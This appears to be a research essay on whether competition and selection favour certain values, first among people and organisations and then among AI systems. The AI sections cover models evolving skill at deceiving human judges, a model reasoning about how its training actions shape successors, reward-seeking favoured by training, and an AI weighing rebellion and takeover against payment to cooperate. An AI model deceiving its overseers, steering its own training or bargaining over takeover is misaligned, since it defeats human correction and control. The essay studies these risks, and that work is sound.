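Some final values are also easier to keep and pursue than others. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano considers whether people could copy any strategy that an AI with different goals might use to gain influence. A reader's comment, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, lists several obstacles that depend on the goals. Groups can more easily coordinate around simple goals and build institutions to pursue goals whose success is easy to check. Some values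 also require people to stay alive, because only they know what they will eventually want to spend resources on. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible has few of these problems. Selection may therefore favour simple values even among agents that are equally patient and well informed.

### Planners against built-in drives

Christiano's other explanation for the past is that animals do not plan far ahead. Their direct drives to eat, mate and defend territory make their lineages grow. Similarly, he thinks organisations that value expansion for its own sake can expand aggressively, while those that see it as a means find it harder to expand without compromising their values.

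Christiano expects this disadvantage to disappear if people can build organisations or machines that plan properly. In the comments, Wei Dai questioned the assumption that such planners could outcompete agents without this ability, or at least survive alongside them. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. Dai then explained that he was worried about the planners people could build in time. Those with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs, even if one could survive as the only power in the world.

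Whether selection favours agents that plan depends on how much the ability to plan reduces their reproduction in other ways. In the example from Samuelson and Swinkels, the animal that understands its situation reproduces successfully about 6% more often than the one guided by its appetite. If its larger brain reduces its number of offspring by more than that, selection favours the animal guided by appetite. The gain from understanding should be greater when conditions change often, since an appetite that suits one environment may be useless in the next.

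Dai returned to the issue in 2019, arguing that an AI that respects its users' short-term preferences would have trouble competing with one that does not. Users make mistakes, and may be unable to copy a strategy they can't understand. Christiano answered that the preferences he had in mind include the wish to "acquire flexible influence" for later use. That would reduce the disadvantage, but only if the AI can recognise which resources will be useful later in cases where its users can't.

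### Fanatics and doubters

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) challenges the idea that patient agents with different values will do equally well. The model includes people who share Christiano's values for the distant future, fanatics who care as much about it but want something very different, and a short-sighted majority.

Without fanatics, the first group takes over if its numbers grow faster than the majority's. With an advantage of 10% per period, it would grow from 1% of the population to 5% in about 17 periods and to half in about 48. Crawford gives 7 periods for the rise to 5%, which is too few. Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% of the population. The growth rates are 1 for the majority, 1.5 for the first group and 1.8 for the fanatics. The first group's share rises to just over 20% after about eight periods and then falls. After 20 periods,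 the fanatics make up almost 99% of the population.

Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently, but thinks it equally unlikely that altruists will always grow faster than all of them. Fanatics attract people in times of crisis with simple ideas, a strong group identity and appeals to fear, and some use violence. Altruists who cared only about the distant result could copy all of these methods, but those who also object to lying or killing could not, and would grow more slowly if such methods worked. Christiano's equality between final values therefore applies best to agents that care only about outcomes.

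Crawford also argues that far-sighted altruists may hesitate to do anything drastic, because they know that they cannot foresee all the consequences and might change their minds about what is valuable. A politician who thinks only about the next few years has less reason to hesitate, and may still change institutions in ways that last for centuries. This is a good objection to the claim that caring about the future is enough to gain influence over it. But patient agents differ in how much they doubt themselves, so over many generations selection could favour those most certain of their values, whether or not they had good reason to be.

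### When rivals can see what an agent wants

An agent's final value can also affect its success by changing how others treat it. In the game between Farmers and Sheriffs, a Farmer's impatience protected her only because Sheriffs knew about it. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, study a similar effect with altruism and spite. Two players choose levels of effort, a₁ and a₂. The first player's fitness is

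a₁ × (κa₂ + m − a₁),

where m is a positive constant and κ measures how much the other player's effort helps or harms. The second player's fitness has the same form. Each player maximises its own fitness plus α times its rival's, so a player with a positive α is altruistic and one with a negative α is spiteful. Both players know each other's α. In earlier work, Possajennikov found that the only stable value is

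α = κ / (2 − κ).

Suppose m is 1. Two boats that fish the same stock harm each other, so let κ be −1, which makes the stable α equal to −1/3. Two neighbours whose work benefits both might have a κ of 0.5, which gives a stable α of 1/3. Their fitness is as follows.

| Players | Fishing boats | Helpful neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Both care only about their own fitness | 0.111 each | 0.444 each |
| One has the stable α, the other cares only about its own fitness | 0.120 and 0.090 | 0.446 and 0.465 |
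| Both have the stable α | 0.094 each | 0.469 each |

A fisher who cares only about his own fitness knows that a spiteful rival will fish hard, so he fishes less. This raises the spiteful fisher's fitness from 0.111 to 0.120. Once everyone is spiteful, they all do worse than if nobody were, but a fisher who gave up his spite would do worse still. In the neighbours' game, an altruist's extra effort encourages the other neighbour to work harder, and the altruist gains more from this than he loses through the extra effort. In both games, agents that care only about fitness lose to agents that also care about something else.

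This works only against rivals who adjust their effort in response, so DiGiovanni and colleagues add players who always make the same effort. A boat that always fishes at 1/3, the level two self-interested boats would choose, won't fish less in response to a spiteful rival, and the rival gets only 0.108 against it. With such players in the population, altruism or spite is no longer the only stable outcome. If planning lowers a player's payoff even slightly, the players who always make the same effort win.

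Planners do better when they face several games, because a player with fixed rules needs a separate rule for each game, while a planner can use one objective for all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of 10 players for 30 rounds with two versions of the game. The penalty was 0.00001 for planning and 0.001 or 0.002 for each separate rule or objective. Planners almost always took over the population, unless the two games were nearly alike or one was extremely rare. They were altruistic or spiteful when the players' efforts affected each other strongly enough.

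DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for each rule to about the smallest value that produced this result, so the simulations show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often. They acknowledge that the penalty may seem unrealistically high compared with the one for planning, but argue that an animal incurs the planning penalty only once and the penalty for separate rules repeatedly. The result partly supports Hanson, since varied conditions favour a general objective over a collection of habits, but the favoured objective is not the agent's own reproduction.

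Agents also have reason to fake their objectives. If rivals couldn't tell the difference, a fisher who only seemed spiteful would scare them off as well as one who really was, so real spite would bring no advantage. Hanson later revised his prediction for a related reason. In *More On Evolved Values*, he suggests that agents may know at some level that they want long-term evolutionary impact, while the conscious mind works as a "press secretary" that professes more attractive values. What such agents told others, or even themselves, about their values would then be poor evidence of what selection had favoured.

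### Agreements to stop competing

Agents that understand selection may also decide to stop it. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the spread of farming as an example of what can happen when nobody can stop it. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, but no one at the time could have organised the whole world to prevent it.

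Assadi identifies three developments that might let people choose their future instead of leaving it to competition. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people don't want. Many separate powers could agree to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could safely ignore its competitors. Assadi finds it hard to see how people could stop competition from determining the outcome if none of these happens. Someone who agrees, and who gives each development an even chance if the earlier ones don't happen, should put the probability that competition determines the outcome at one in eight or more.

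An agreement to stop competing would preserve whatever mixture of values existed at the time. If the savers in Christiano's case agreed after 50 periods to keep their shares fixed, the altruists and the shrine-builders would have only about 7% each, and the impatient would have the rest. Forethought similarly argues that patient values may not have time to win if people soon make major decisions that last.

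Trade might give patient agents more influence before then. Leaving aside diminishing returns, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values a unit of resources 100 periods away at 0.37 units now, while one with a factor of 0.95 values it at 0.006. The impatient agent should be willing to sell its claim on the distant future for very little. Forethought suggests that such trades could let patient agents gain control of the future much faster than saving would. This would work only if the impatient agents' successors honoured the sale.

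Hanson thinks the drawbacks of stopping evolution would be too great. It would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. This would risk slow decay and would protect the civilisation's values only until it met aliens who had kept competing. He allows that there may be several stable outcomes, including some in which the agents that reproduce most also promote other things people value. But he expects the conditions for such an outcome to be hard to maintain for long.

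## Do the same arguments hold for artificial agents?

People largely decide which AI systems to copy and how much computing power each one gets, so competition among AIs need not reward the same traits as competition among animals or investors. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will favour selfish AIs anyway. He expects competition among companies and armed forces to spread AIs that deceive people and gain power at their expense. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that breeding differs from natural selection. Breeders keep the animals that suit them, which is why many domestic animals are tamer than their wild ancestors.

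### AIs that design their successors

Breeders may still get traits they did not want. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness. Biological mutations are small and can reverse, but an AI may design a successor very different from itself. Harris therefore represents the possible programs as a tree that branches forever and never returns to an earlier design.

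In each generation, a lineage's size multiplies by the average fitness of its current members. Its long-run growth factor, which Harris calls the lineage exponent, is the value that

(F₀ × F₁ × … × F_(T−1))^(1/T)

approaches as T increases, where F₀, F₁ and so on are the average fitness in each generation. Like Robson's criterion for shared and independent risks, it uses the ordinary average within a generation and the geometric mean across generations.

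A program that does badly now can still have a higher exponent if its successors do better. Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.3 and only copies itself. Program B and its successors have a fitness of 1 for ten generations and 1.5 from then on. If the two start in equal numbers, B's lineage shrinks to 7% of the population after ten generations but overtakes A's after 29. B need not plan any of this, because the outcome depends only on the successors it produces. But people who judged each program by its immediate results might shut B's lineage down before it recovered.

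The model also gives a reason for boldness that Harris does not discuss. Suppose a program's successors have a fitness of 2 or 0.6 with equal chance, and each then copies itself exactly. A more cautious program always produces successors with a fitness of 1.4. The risky designs average only 1.3, but over two generations they multiply by 2.18, against 1.96 for the cautious ones. This is because the better designs make up a growing share of the lineage, whose long-run growth approaches a factor of 2 per generation. A good design passes on its advantage, unlike a lucky toss in the running bet, which does not improve the next toss. Selection therefore favours bold experiments with designs if the lineage can try many of them and the failures do not harm the rest.

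Fitness does not have to rise in Harris's model, since each program could design a slightly worse successor forever. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. Locked copies preserve each good design, and the best of them outgrow everything else, so they eventually make up almost the whole population. Under the weaker condition that each program has at least a 10% chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, the theorem guarantees long-run growth of only 10% of the highest reachable fitness.

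AIs with high fitness may not be what people want. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of real capability and skill at deceiving human judges. If the two evolve independently and locked copies preserve good designs, the population ends up with as much of both as it can reach. This result assumes that deception does not reduce capability. If it did, selection would favour whichever combination earned the most computing power. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular.

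### AIs that respond to their training

Harris's programs cannot adjust to how people select them, but real AIs may be able to. The safety laboratory Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026) that the language model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Christiano's argument relies on agents that protect their values in this way, but occasional reasoning by one model is far from a reliable strategy.

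Training also selects among strategies within a single model, because it strengthens whichever ones earn reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward itself. Similarly, in simulations by DiGiovanni and colleagues, planners with one general objective beat players who needed a separate rule for each game. Varied training could also favour gathering resources if it helps with most tasks.

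### Agents that can run out of resources

An AI's circumstances can change how it treats risk even if its objective stays the same. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that try to maximise their expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Each agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop, but it doesn't bear any losses beyond that point.

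This rule makes risk more attractive because the agent ignores any loss larger than its budget. But it also makes survival more valuable, because an agent that stops loses all its later rewards.

In one example, an AI assistant treats a person's satisfaction as its budget, and the conversation ends if satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant has three possible responses.

| Response | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average reward if satisfaction is 10 |
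|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and satisfaction at 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, because it can lose only 10 points however angry the person becomes. It does the same whenever satisfaction is below 50, and gives the moderate answer above that.

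With a thousand rounds left and satisfaction at 10, the agent should start by asking for more detail. A 5% chance of ending the conversation would reduce its expected score by more than 300 points. Raising satisfaction to 20 with safe questions would take ten rounds instead of one, but that delay would reduce its score by only about 60 points.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget always takes the option with the highest average reward, and that the budget required falls as the end of the task approaches. A single risk-neutral objective can therefore produce reckless, cautious or neutral choices. An AI that is careful early in a long task may become reckless near the end if its resources are low, and the people it works for may bear the losses it ignores.

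### How language models treat gambles

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, also measured existing language models' attitudes to risk by offering them a choice between a sure number of tokens and an equal chance of 20 tokens or none. OpenAI's full-size models have moved towards risk neutrality. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on the test's one-token scale.

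Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more risk-neutral because they choose by calculating the average payoff. Early models came closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering or saw all the guaranteed amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. Some recent models still treat risk differently depending on the situation. Kimi K3, for example, valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.76 when choosing for a person.

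In another test, four leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The gamble paid either 50% or 150% of an average amount, which increased from $10 to $10 million. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 would give up about 8% of the average to get a sure payment instead, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 24%. An agent with log utility and no other wealth would give up 13%, and one with γ = 2 would give up 25%. At high stakes, then, these models answered roughly like agents with moderate relative risk aversion.

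This is weak evidence about selection, because the models' attitudes come from training and haven't been tested in a contest for resources. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that a model's answers about hypothetical gambles may not predict what it does when it acts on its own.

### A proposal to make AIs cautious

The philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to have constant absolute risk aversion. If such an AI turned out to want something its developers did not intend, they could pay it to cooperate. Its utility function is

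u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is its wealth in dollars and α is 0.01 in their main example. Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels, and gets nothing if it fails. If it cooperates, people promise it x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to it. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

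which requires x to be more than 100 × ln 51, or about $393. The AI therefore prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. A risk-neutral AI in the same position would demand about 98% of the universe.

If the cautious AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about ten cents a day. But the AI will accept only if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so no offer would satisfy an AI that was almost certain to win. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because if α were above about 0.07, the AI would turn down the deal and take a 99% chance of stealing $10.

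Thornley and MacAskill concede that these preferences seem unwise, but argue that an intelligent AI would have no reason to abandon them. The AI maximises expected utility, so nobody can offer it a series of trades that it would accept one by one but that would leave it worse off overall. Long-run arguments against risk aversion give it no reason to change either, as the example of Samuelson's bet showed. The same applies when many copies of the AI each face one gamble. Copies with many other kinds of risk aversion might agree to gamble together because their luck would average out, but copies of this AI would see no benefit in that.

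The argument shows that the preferences are consistent, but it is less convincing on whether an AI would keep them if it wanted money only as a means to something else. If each dollar always buys one more paperclip, an AI that values paperclips in proportion to their number must be risk-neutral about dollars. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that training would change what such an AI ultimately values, since an AI that chose irrationally or had false beliefs about money would do badly in the rest of its training. Even then, its attitude to money would depend on what money could buy. If a new technology made paperclips ten times cheaper, an AI with constant absolute risk aversion about paperclips would become ten times more risk-averse about dollars.

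### What caution costs in a contest for wealth

Such an AI would fall behind in a contest for wealth. Thornley and MacAskill do not calculate by how much, but their utility function implies the following result. Suppose the AI can keep its money safely without interest, or put x dollars into an asset that gains 100% or loses 40% with equal chance. If it holds w dollars, its expected utility is

1 − e^(−αw) × ½(e^(−αx) + e^(0.4αx)).

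The AI's wealth appears only in the first exponential, so the best x does not depend on it. That x is

x = ln(2.5) / (1.4α),

or about $65 when α is 0.01. The AI puts $65 into the asset whether it owns $1,000 or $1 billion, and gains about $20 a period on average. Planning ahead makes no difference, because the same calculation applies in every period. An agent with log utility would instead put 75% of its wealth into the asset each period.

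The table compares the typical wealth of three agents that each start with $1,000.

| Amount in the risky asset | After 100 periods | After 200 periods |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | $3,000 | $4,900 |
| 5% of wealth | $4,200 | $17,400 |
| 75% of wealth (log utility) | $25.5 million | $651 billion |

After 100 periods, the AI has only about 0.01% of its and the log agent's combined wealth. Even an agent that risks just 5% of its wealth eventually becomes much richer than the AI, because risking a fixed proportion produces exponential growth whenever the long-run growth rate is positive, while risking a fixed sum produces only linear growth.

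The AI falls behind much more slowly if safe investments also grow. In the running bet, its long-run growth factor approaches the safe option's 1.2, so it falls behind the log agent, whose factor is 1.212, by only about 1% a period. It can also gain from having more independent gambles available, because it puts a fixed sum into each one. But to keep up with agents that invest in proportion to their wealth, it would need the number of gambles to grow as fast as its wealth.

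Thornley and MacAskill count slow growth as a safety benefit, because an AI that avoids risky investments can hardly become rich enough to gradually take control of civilisation. Slow growth protects people from the cautious AI, but not from bolder AIs that invest in proportion to their wealth.

However, an AI's wealth need not determine how widely it spreads. In Harris's model, people allocate computing power, and they might keep copying a cautious AI because it is useful to them. Thornley and MacAskill point out that people could pay such an AI in a way that makes it willing to take risks with their money. For example, a company might pay the AI about $60 for a profit of $500,000, $230 for a profit of $1 million and nothing for no profit. The AI would then be indifferent between a certain profit of $500,000 and an even chance of $1 million or nothing, as a risk-neutral company would be.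 Its caution about its own money would not make it less useful to the company, so the company need not select against it.

### Whether trained caution extends to high stakes

Developers can offer AIs only small gambles in training, so the caution they learn has to carry over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Before training, it chose the safe, cooperative option in 2% of cases with astronomically high stakes. After training at low stakes, the results depended on the method:

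- About 70% when it learned from worked examples of risk-averse answers, with or without added examples in which several options were equally good.
- 52% when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers.
- 39% when the researchers left its training unchanged and adjusted its internal activations as it answered.

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but Zhang and colleagues do not consider it reliable enough to be a safeguard. An AI that chose the safe option 70% of the time, independently on each occasion, would have about a 3% chance of choosing it ten times in a row. Selection could then magnify the failures, because the few AIs that gambled and won would hold far more resources than the rest.

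In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be risk-averse by describing a character instead of giving examples of the gambles in the test. They gave a copy of each model a written description of a risk-averse agent and trained the original to respond as the copy would. Statements about what kind of agent the AI was worked better than rules about what to do. When they changed the format of the test, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger one became too cautious after character training.

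As a side effect, the training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards in a set of written questions. Dhoot and colleagues did not test whether the models would also act this way with real resources. If the models did, training for caution would weaken an AI in a contest for wealth both because it would save less and because it would keep only a fixed sum in risky assets.
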